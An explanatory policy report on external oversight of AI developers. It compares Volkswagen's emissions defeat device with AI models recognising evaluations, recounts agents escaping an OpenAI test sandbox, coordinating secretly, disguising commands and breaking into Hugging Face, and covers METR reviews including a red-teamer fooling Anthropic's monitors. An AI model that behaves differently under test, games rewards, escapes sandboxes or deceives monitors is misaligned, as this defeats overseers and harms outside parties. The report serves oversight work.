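Mayor Zohran Mamdani has since increased the department's budget and staff, and a new research and analytics division gives it more capacity for complex investigations, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in early 2026. Algorithmic decision-making is one of his priorities, and The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that his plan for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also orders a study of how these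 tools affect employees. The extra staff should help the department catch more violations, but will not make the impact ratio more informative.

### Was the simple audit a mistake?

The law's weaknesses made one another worse. Auditors only had to perform a narrow calculation, employers decided whether to have an audit at all, and the regulator relied on complaints from people who could not see what had happened to them. More skilled or more independent auditors would have changed little, because the law did not require them to look further and companies that considered themselves exempt would not have hired them.

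A law on frontier AI would avoid part of this problem because only a few well-known companies train frontier models, whereas New York has thousands of employers and nobody knows how many use hiring software. But a legislature could easily repeat the city's narrow method by having an auditor confirm one agreed score from data that the developer supplies.

Starting with a simple metric is defensible. The city borrowed a ratio that employment lawyers already knew, and small firms could probably afford to have it calculated, whereas they could hardly have paid for a full investigation of a vendor's model. Employers that use the same tool can share an audit if they contribute any data they have, and a firm that has never used the tool can rely on other employers' data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe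 software they built to streamline the process. Several auditors also told Groves and colleagues that a mandatory, standardised metric was important, if it suited its purpose.

Some of the law's benefits do not appear in the ratios. One auditor said the work had got clients to think about how they used AI. Another compared the law to a first pancake, which is always "pretty awful" but makes the later ones better.

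This defence justifies the calculation better than it justifies the rest of the law. Even with a cheap test, the regulator need not wait for complaints, and the city could have asked employers to declare which hiring tools they use and how much weight they give them. Groves and colleagues recommend a central public register of audits, which would at least have saved job seekers from having to search for them. They also suggest making vendors responsible for audits. That might cost small employers less than commissioning their own, but many vendors are based outside New York City, where the city has limited power over them.

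## Volkswagen's diesels and AI models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2015 passed the official US emissions test because their software detected the test and cut pollution only while it was running. University researchers found higher emissions when they measured the cars on the road, and regulators then made the company explain the difference. Some AI models can also recognise a test, so they may behave differently during an evaluation than they do in use.

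### How the cars recognised the test

Before a carmaker can sell a car in the United States, it must show the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the car meets the emission limits and get a certificate of conformity. In the emissions test, a driver follows a set pattern of speeds while the car's wheels turn on the rollers of a dynamometer. The main pattern lasts 31 minutes and covers 17.8 km, at an average of 34 km/h and never above 91 km/h. Other patterns add hard acceleration or air conditioning, and all of the patterns are public.

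A fixed pattern is useful because traffic, hills and weather all change what a car emits, which makes it hard to compare cars driven on different roads or days. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, found that the average speed on one Los Angeles route fell from 78 km/h to 42 km/h in heavy traffic. On the rollers every car faces the same conditions. But ordinary drivers almost never reproduce a published sequence of speeds, so a computer that monitors the car's speed can tell a test from a normal journey.

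Volkswagen's engineers began work on a new diesel engine in 2006. They concluded that it could not meet the new US limit on nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and asthma attacks, and still attract enough buyers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, their software recognised "the standard published drive cycles" used in emissions tests and ran the emission controls properly during them. The rest of the time it reduced the controls sharply, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. US law calls such software a defeat device.

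James Liang, an engineer who worked on Volkswagen's test-detecting software, admitted in a plea agreement that warranty claims had risen as the cars aged (reposted by Equipo Nizkor as *Text of the plea agreement*, 2016). Some colleagues blamed the strain of running too long in test mode. Liang helped to make the software better at recognising when a test was over, and Volkswagen sent the change to customers in about 2014 in an update that was supposed to improve their cars.

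The EPA should have been able to imagine this. *Volkswagen, Defeat Devices, and the Clean Air Act* (Canis, Lattanzio and colleagues, 2016) lists defeat-device cases going back to the 1970s, including one in which Volkswagen paid a $120,000 penalty in 1974. But carmakers did much of the testing themselves, even on cars already in use, and the EPA's own laboratory checked only a few dozen vehicles a year. The United States required on-road checks for heavy vehicles but not for cars.

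### What the researchers measured on the road

The study that exposed Volkswagen was meant to show European legislators that diesel cars could pollute less. European researchers had found that diesels on the road emitted, on average, four to seven times the European limits for nitrogen oxides. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research organisation, looked for cleaner diesels in the United States, where the limits were stricter, and hired a team at West Virginia University. Arvind Thiruvengadam, a member of the team, puts the award at about $69,387 in the slides *WVU Emissions Research and the VW Saga* (2019) and says that serendipity played a major role.

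The team tested three cars in spring 2013. Its report does not name them, but Thiruvengadam later identified them as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. The researchers rented the Jetta and the BMW from two agencies and got the Passat from a private owner, so the manufacturers could not pick or prepare the cars. After checking each car for fault codes, the researchers fitted it with portable instruments that measured the exhaust as they drove.

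They used five routes: a Los Angeles motorway, the centres of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and a mountain road that climbs about 1,000 metres. The route through central Los Angeles largely followed the streets on which regulators had modelled the official test. They also drove the Passat nearly 4,000 km between Los Angeles and Seattle. The California Air Resources Board, the state's regulator, tested the two Volkswagens on the official cycle in its laboratory.

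| Car | Nitrogen oxides in the laboratory | Nitrogen oxides on the five road routes |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | A little over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Not tested there | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on the mountain route |

The road results were hard to dismiss because the same cars had also been tested in the laboratory. The official cycle also includes a cold start, which normally raises emissions, whereas the researchers began the road tests with warm engines. Driving conditions did affect emissions. The Passat averaged six times the limit on the long journey but fell below it on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h. The BMW's results suggested that a diesel could meet the limit in most conditions.

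The team could not tell why the Volkswagens polluted so much. Thiruvengadam states that it "did not find any defeat devices" and that three cars could not have settled the matter. The researchers had measured exhaust emissions but had not examined the software, and a design flaw might have produced similar numbers. An AI evaluator with black-box access is in roughly the same position.

The university centre had done work for manufacturers, and more than 250 of its former students and staff worked for manufacturers or regulators. But its client for this study was the ICCT, which did not sell diesels.

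### From a discrepancy to an admission

After the study came out, Oliver Schmidt, who ran Volkswagen's environmental office in the United States, wrote to a colleague, "It should first be decided whether we are honest." The California Air Resources Board and the EPA followed up on the findings, and California tested the cars again. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the agencies asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions, and for more than 18 months its employees supplied data and presentations that pointed to innocent mechanical problems.

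In December 2014 Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall. According to Liang's plea agreement, the repair lowered emissions on the road in some cars but left the defeat device in place. An examiner who checked only whether emissions were falling might have closed the case then. California and the EPA kept asking for an explanation, and on September 3, 2015 Volkswagen's engineers admitted what the software did.

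The agencies announced the violations on September 18. The EPA also said it would not certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesels, so they could not be sold in the United States. It then tested every 2015 and 2016 diesel car model on the market for defeat devices, while the California Air Resources Board told manufacturers that it would use enhanced test procedures (*Statement by CARB regarding enhanced testing of modern light-duty diesel engines*). In a letter to Volkswagen that November, the California Air Resources Board (2015) reported evidence of a defeat device in the company's larger, 3.0-litre engines as well. Volkswagen later pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. One of the civil settlements requires it to test its cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment the university had used.

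The researchers could publish a troubling result, but only the regulators could demand an explanation or stop sales. For years, though, the regulators had relied on laboratory tests that the cars were designed to pass. Researchers in Europe had already measured high emissions on the road, but regulators there had little of this power. Canis and colleagues point out that European limits applied only when a car was produced, without the later checks that US rules required.

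### Evaluation awareness in AI models

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. Recognition and changed behaviour need separate evidence, because a model might recognise a test and still behave as it would have otherwise.

There is strong evidence that AI models can recognise a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a study with co-authors from UK AISI, gave 12 models 746 records of AI sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model a few questions about whether a record came from a test. Scores show roughly how often a model would rate a test as more test-like than a real session if it saw one of each, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 89% (Claude Opus 4.6). For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the company's newest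 model in the study scored higher than its older ones. The study did not include the strongest models of late 2026, but this trend gives little reason to expect them to do worse.

These scores probably overstate what a model notices without prompting, since the researchers asked the question directly. But models also raise the subject themselves. Li and colleagues cite 2025 work in which Apollo Research saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being evaluated in up to a third of runs testing for scheming, the secret pursuit of a goal its developers do not want. Anthropic reported the same year that the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned such suspicions rose from 20% to 80% during its training. By May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark had all speculated during evaluations that they were being tested.

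To find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to alter that recognition and measure the effect. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the organisation AVERI, describes an experiment in which researchers edited the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3 (the reasoning it writes before it answers). When they removed passages about being evaluated, the rate of covert actions, such as hiding relevant information, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In another comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. Anthropic suppressed internal signals of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and found some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour.

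This effect is real but differs from Volkswagen's. The cars had two distinct modes, whereas o3 took covert actions in every condition, but fewer when its reasoning mentioned a test. Test results can also be wrong in either direction. Li and colleagues note that a model might behave worse in a test because it believes its actions there have no consequences, or might deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities. An evaluator therefore cannot correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that a model is always somewhat more dangerous than its results suggest.

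### Deceit that nobody planned

Liang admitted that Volkswagen's engineers had planned the software to cheat the standard tests and knew the EPA would not certify the cars if it found out. An AI model can develop the ability to recognise a test without anyone planning it. Apollo Research attributes this evaluation awareness to a general ability to reason about one's circumstances, which develops in training because it helps a model reach its goals. Li and colleagues cite research on o3 which found that related reasoning emerged from training that aimed only to make the model more capable.

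People at Volkswagen knew that the cars behaved differently under test, so persistent questions and the threat of prosecution could eventually get them to admit it. An AI company's staff may answer every question honestly and still not know how their model behaves when it detects no sign of a test. A law against lying to the regulator would not help much in that case, and a duty to investigate the problem and report the results would help more.

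The developer also has its own reasons to find out whether a model behaves well only in tests, since such a model can harm the developer's customers. But the developer's interests differ somewhat from the public's, because an unwelcome result could delay a release.

### What outside evaluators would need

The Volkswagen case suggests that using outside evaluators would not be enough to solve the problem. California's laboratory was independent of Volkswagen, yet the cars passed when it ran the official cycle. The university team detected the problem because it measured the cars under different conditions. An independent evaluator who sends test questions to an AI model through black-box access is in much the same position as the laboratory, because the model may recognise the evaluator's questions as easily as the developer's.

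One response is to make the test less predictable. The European Commission was already considering randomly generated driving cycles for cars, along with road tests, when Thompson and colleagues wrote their report. It is harder to do the same for AI. Driving a car up a mountain puts the same demands on the engine whether or not the driver is a researcher, but when a researcher invents an office and asks a model to handle its email, the model may notice that the office is not quite real.

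Apollo Research concludes that evaluators should assume that evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects any black-box result. That goes further than the evidence, which covers only some models and some kinds of test, and it comes from an organisation that would benefit from the access it recommends. But the experiments on o3, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview support its narrower point, because none of them would have been possible with black-box access.

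Apollo Research asks for access to a model's full chain of thought and activations, the ability to train the model further, and versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer can suppress a model's evaluation awareness in its own tests, outside evaluators should be able to do so too. In general, outside evaluators should have whatever access the developer's own evaluators had, unless the developer can show that they do not need it. The European Union's code of practice already lists several of these kinds of access for in-house evaluators.

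Activations matter because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview stated that it might be in a test 0.8% of the time, while its internal activity showed unstated recognition 6.5% of the time. An evaluator who read only the chain of thought would have missed most of these cases. Apollo Research also argues that it is easier to train a model to hide its reasoning than to remove the underlying signals.

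Even white-box access would not show conclusively whether a model recognises a test. Volkswagen's engineers had written a rule into their software, and anyone who found it would have known what it did. Nobody writes such a rule into an AI model, so evaluators have to infer recognition from patterns of numbers, and their estimates depend on the method. Another Anthropic analysis, which translated internal activity into words, found signs of unstated awareness 16% of the time. No agreed true rate exists for checking either figure. Suppressing the signals may also disturb other parts of the model, so the resulting behaviour might not match what users would see.

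Records of real use come closer to a road test. An evaluator could search them for misbehaviour that never appeared in tests, or use them to build more realistic tests. In 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed a version of the second idea, in which a new model rewrites the last answer in a real conversation between a user and an earlier model. Li and colleagues tried this method and still found traces of the earlier model's style, even after replacing the last nine messages. These traces affected how much the conversations seemed like tests to the models judging them, so reused conversations are not a perfect substitute for real ones.

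The records have other limits. Li and colleagues used records from public collections, which probably do not match any one company's traffic. The companies hold far better records, but these contain customers' private data. A dangerous behaviour that occurs once in ten million conversations may not appear in the sample an evaluator reads, and a model that hides its actions well may leave little evidence in them. An unreleased model has no record of public use.

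## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of agents carrying out an attack without authorisation. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

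### How the agents got out

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. An agent proves success by retrieving hidden data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It ran each agent in a sandbox that was supposed to cut it off from the internet and from other agents. But the agents could all download software from the same internal server, and they found ways to use it to pass messages and reach the internet.

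Impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to try. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among these 198.

The behaviour began in training, months before the attack. The earliest trace OpenAI found is a file that agents wrote to the server on April 20.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI knew or did |
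|---|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Left notes for each other on the server during training | No known response |
| May 26 | Used the server to reach the internet | At about this time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator control of the server during an ExploitGym test | Staff followed up an alert, traced it to the test and decided not to stop it |
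| July 4–5 | Overloaded the server until it failed | Staff discovered the takeover and shut the server down |
| July 7–8 | Set up a new message board and reached the internet again | OpenAI had restarted its hacking tests on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| July 19–20 | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | An alert on July 19 led staff to connect the agents to Hugging Face the next day |

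Once the agents could run code at Hugging Face, they took less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access to several groups of its servers. They also copied four private code repositories.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On July 20, it told Hugging Face that OpenAI models were probably involved, and it told the public on July 21.

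The first disclosure came quickly, but the rest came out in stages. By late July, Fortune (2026) had reported that OpenAI admitted the agents had broken into four accounts on four public services. On August 5, at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI described the months of secret messages and the earlier takeover of its server. It published a full technical report on August 26, in which it acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

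### Six days inside OpenAI

On July 29, METR and OpenAI agreed on an independent investigation. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on the same day as OpenAI's report.

The original plan was for a single two-day visit, which would have given the investigators only a small sample of transcripts chosen by OpenAI. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that this left gaps, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied a much broader set. The investigators eventually had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and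 files from the message board, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

METR could not search OpenAI's systems itself or run the main model, which OpenAI had also blocked its own researchers from using. METR and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions, all about the models, the tests and what the agents did. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its response, so METR did not assess the decision on June 27 to let the test continue.

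METR took no fee, but it accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing, apart from the removals it points out. OpenAI limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas METR's private report to the company contained more than 100.

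METR also admits that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its judgement calls in drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. This type of pressure can lead to capture, and it existed here without any payment.

### What METR added to the company's account

METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Earlier accounts had suggested one or two agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Some agents assigned work to others, and some risked failing their own task to get information for the group.

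METR also disagreed with OpenAI about the agents' motive. OpenAI had said that the agents were looking for solutions to the benchmark, and it still described the attack that way in its August report. METR found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they expected the scoring system to check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating, so they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

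The two reports are also hard to reconcile on concealment. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which an agent ran one command but made it look as if it had run another. The two reports may describe different records, and the cases METR found were small, obvious trials. But METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside the scope of METR's work, so no independent party has resolved the difference.

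METR could not rule out more skilful tampering that left no trace. It also did not establish how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The transcripts were too long for people to read in six days, so the investigators had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and METR could not rule out that the agents had lied. Future investigators will probably face the same problem.

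### The Senate hearing

METR's president, Chris Painter, presented the findings to a Senate subcommittee on September 30. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) also covers patterns across the industry and ways to anticipate future incidents. He told the senators that the agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating, and that the attack on Hugging Face was "just an offshoot" of a more ambitious goal (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to appear.

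The senators could publicise the findings, but no regulator had the power to order OpenAI to change its testing. The day before the hearing, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California, seeking an order barring the company's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

### Would a test before release have come too late?

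On September 29, Apollo Research argued that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the incident. It cited internal deployment, evaluation awareness, and the company's controls, because many risks depend on those controls as much as on the model.

This case illustrates the points about internal deployment and company controls. METR attributes about 95% of the agents to the internal research model, which a pre-release test would never have covered. OpenAI's review of one of the training runs behind that model found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common as training went on, and that serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply. In some cases the model had earned a reward for cheating, which reinforced the behaviour.

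A test of the finished product could even have been misleading. In OpenAI's early experiments, the tendency to break into surrounding systems fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. Such a result would be good news for customers, but evaluators would learn little from it about the research environment, which lacked those protections.

Apollo Research's claim is a little too strong for the other 5% of the agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released. A thorough test with the safeguards off and plenty of time might have shown that the model was ready to cheat. But testers would have been unlikely to see hundreds of agents cooperating unless they had run hundreds at once on a shared server.

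### Would an embedded evaluator have noticed?

OpenAI employees saw the warning signs. A team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in May, and in June security staff traced an alert to the agents. In July they found that agents had taken over a server, yet the tests resumed two days later. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or realise how much the communication between agents mattered.

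An embedded evaluator assigned to look for this behaviour might have recognised its importance sooner. But the evaluator would have needed access to security alerts and internal discussions, where the clearest warnings appeared, as well as to models and transcripts. The evaluator would also have needed a way to escalate the June alert beyond the staff who had decided to let the test run.

The volume of work is also an issue. METR needed six days and a lot of computing power to understand the incident, even though it knew what it was looking for. Apollo Research concedes that developers have far more context about their own training runs than outsiders can realistically gain.

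An embedded evaluator would probably have had a better chance before the incident, by asking which agents the company monitored. OpenAI had concentrated on monitoring agents' reasoning in coding work by its employees, and monitored it much less in research tests. An evaluator could have found that gap without reading any messages between agents. OpenAI says the monitoring system it has since introduced would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

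### Would compulsory reporting have been enough?

How much a reporting duty would have changed depends on what a company must report. A duty that began only when an outsider suffered harm would have changed little, since OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. If a company instead had 72 hours to report any case in which agents took control of its internal systems, OpenAI's report would have been due on July 8, because it found the server takeover on July 5. That was three days before the break-in, and a regulator would have had to read the report, understand it and act in that time. A duty that covered the internet access in May would have left more than six weeks.

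Reporting also depends on the company recognising what it has seen. The staff who let the June test continue might not have thought the event worth reporting. Compulsory reporting would help more with incidents that a company understands but keeps to itself. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes another case, in which OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. The incident became public in September, although OpenAI had apparently known about it for months. At the Senate hearing, Senator Andy Kim raised the concern that many incidents may never come to light.

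After the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed that companies log all such incidents and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, according to The Decoder. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory incident reporting, independent assessment and tests before deployment, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. The tests before deployment would not have covered a model that OpenAI had no plans to deploy.

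### When an outside tester loses control

In August 2026, UK AISI disclosed that agents it was testing had also acted against outsiders. *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the agents ran on Anthropic and OpenAI models and had considerable freedom in tests that involved real external systems. In the most serious case, which Moody quotes at length, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press for approval. It also messaged real people to persuade them to run harmful code. An alert went off when the agent used the anonymity network Tor to get round restrictions.

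Outside testing therefore carries its own risk, because every additional organisation that runs models with fewer safeguards needs secure systems and people who watch the alerts. This is a reason to hold evaluators to the same security and reporting rules as developers, but given what happened at OpenAI, it is a weaker reason to leave the testing to developers.

### Investigation by invitation

Anthropic's agents had also escaped from test environments. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes letters in which 51 members of Congress asked both companies to explain how their agents had hacked other companies. But on December 5, 2026, the front page of METR's website featured its investigation of the OpenAI incident and no equivalent investigation of Anthropic.

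METR calls the OpenAI investigation an excellent precedent, and OpenAI was more open than it had to be. But OpenAI could have refused the investigation, and it chose the dates METR would examine, June 26 to July 13. Those dates left out the weeks in May when an early warning would have been most useful. Evaluators already inside the company could have examined those events as they happened. In November, OpenAI agreed to a pilot of that kind, in which six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining its training, tests and internal use of models.

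## METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has been checking Anthropic's own claims about risk since 2025, whereas its work at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 concerned a single incident. METR's staff at first read drafts and written answers, but later worked in Anthropic's offices, and they became more critical of the company's evidence. The terms on which METR could publish also changed, and in November 2026 Anthropic removed a large amount of material from a METR report for the first time.

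### The pilot review of October 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means harmful action that a model takes on its own initiative and contributes to a later catastrophe, such as hiding a back door in code or poisoning the training data of its successors. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen and judged the overall risk very low.

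For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the unredacted draft, an internal review by Anthropic staff, and sample data from tests of the models' behaviour. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, including that the company had not penalised the model for revealing bad intentions in its chain of thought. METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to compare their accounts with the company's, but had completed only one interview when it published the review. That employee's account broadly matched the company's, though a single interview is a weak check. METR acknowledged that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

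Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on what the models wrote in their chain of thought. A model penalised for what it writes there may learn to hide its reasoning, which makes the chain of thought less useful to anyone monitoring it. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

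METR agreed that the risk was low, though it thought Anthropic was too confident that its tests would expose a model with bad motives. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The published version listed nine minor and three significant ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed many of the problems.

### Doubts about Claude Opus 4.6

Readers of the pilot review could not easily tell how good Anthropic's report had been before METR commented on it. When METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, it published separate reviews of the version it first received and a revised version, and recommended that people read the review of the first version.

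For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared five passages that it had removed from the public version of the risk report and answered more than two dozen questions. METR thought the removals were reasonable, although it said Anthropic could have published some of the information in one of the passages with little downside. It also objected that Anthropic had labeled one passage as removed for "public safety reasons" without mentioning the company's own operational security.

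METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". This conclusion rested partly on the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals from Anthropic's tests, and METR was uncertain about that claim. Many of the tests used artificial scenarios, which the model might have recognised. Testers had also seen the model misbehave in minor ways that Anthropic's main assessment had missed, so the assessment might have missed other misbehaviour.

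Anthropic told METR privately that its own experiments on whether Opus 4.6 could secretly carry out a side task had methodological problems and probably overstated the model's skill. This made METR slightly less worried about that skill but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained unnoticed errors.

In its summary of the review, METR (2026) said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. An evaluator who examines a model before release has no such record to rely on.

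### The missing survey answer

METR relied even more on the public record in its next review, published in May 2026. The review covered a different part of Anthropic's reporting, on the risk that AI will automate research and development. If AI systems took over the work of AI researchers, models might improve faster than anyone could make them safe. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe in this way, because the model could not yet do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company.

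Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer rule much out. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines the survey in detail. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%.

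If all 16 employees had seen a 40% chance that the model would soon meet the threshold, each would have chosen "unlikely", and Anthropic could have reported that nobody thought the model met it. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1% or letting people write in their own percentage.

Five of the 16 employees did not choose "unlikely" at first. Anthropic singled them out for follow-up conversations because their answers implied a higher risk. It reported that they had either had a different or easier threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that the company had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Employees were told that the survey would help Anthropic decide whether the model had reached a stricter safety level, and the questions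 were about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

One of the five never answered the question directly, even after the follow-up. Anthropic believed this person had been "clearly answering something different" and reported that none of the participants thought Opus 4.6 met the threshold. METR objected that the company had counted a missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer. METR learned about the missing answer from private correspondence, and readers could not have discovered it from Anthropic's public report.

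METR also found a gap in the argument. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation, but AI could speed up research dramatically without it. For example, models could write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of the research.

METR nevertheless accepted that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence, but its own tests of Opus 4.6 persuaded it, as did months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported that the model had automated a field of research. METR expected Anthropic to correct the description of the survey. It also suggested that the company track earlier signs of acceleration, such as how much more efficient its training algorithms were becoming.

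### Four companies and a test of the monitors

Also in May, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examines whether the AI agents that companies use internally could start operating outside their developer's control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies let METR test internal models, read their chains of thought and review non-public evidence. METR asked what harm the agents could do, why they might try it and whether they would have the opportunity.

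Charnock and colleagues count a test at Anthropic as the first embedded assessment. It examined whether a misbehaving agent would have the opportunity to get past the company's monitors. A METR researcher played the agent, and METR (2026) reported in June that the researcher had disabled or fooled the monitors "with modest effort". But the monitors had no access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming. With that access, they would have caught the attacks almost immediately. METR therefore concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

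This conclusion is reassuring only if a model has to do its planning where the monitors can read it. But METR had suggested earlier, in the pilot review, that training might teach a model to keep bad motives out of its chain of thought.

METR's tests of models before release remained shorter and narrower. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Mythos 5.1 with the model's reasoning visible. Its evaluation, which it summarised on September 1, relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

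### Employee-like access

That same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei called this the key step in verifying any promise to slow AI development and compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. He said Anthropic would grant this access without waiting for its competitors.

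Anthropic announced on October 15 that the arrangement with METR had begun. It was also working with Accenture and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Six METR employees were in Anthropic's offices, using company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that they could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that the company could not veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic could still require them to remove sensitive information.

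In the earlier reviews, METR asked for information and Anthropic decided what to provide. Evaluators who can search the company's systems may find problems they would not have known to ask about. But Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, pointed out that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

### Is Anthropic improving its models twice as fast?

On November 5, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and a review of what Anthropic had told the public on the subject in August. The work began on August 12 and mostly took place before Anthropic announced employee-like access, so it is not a good test of that arrangement.

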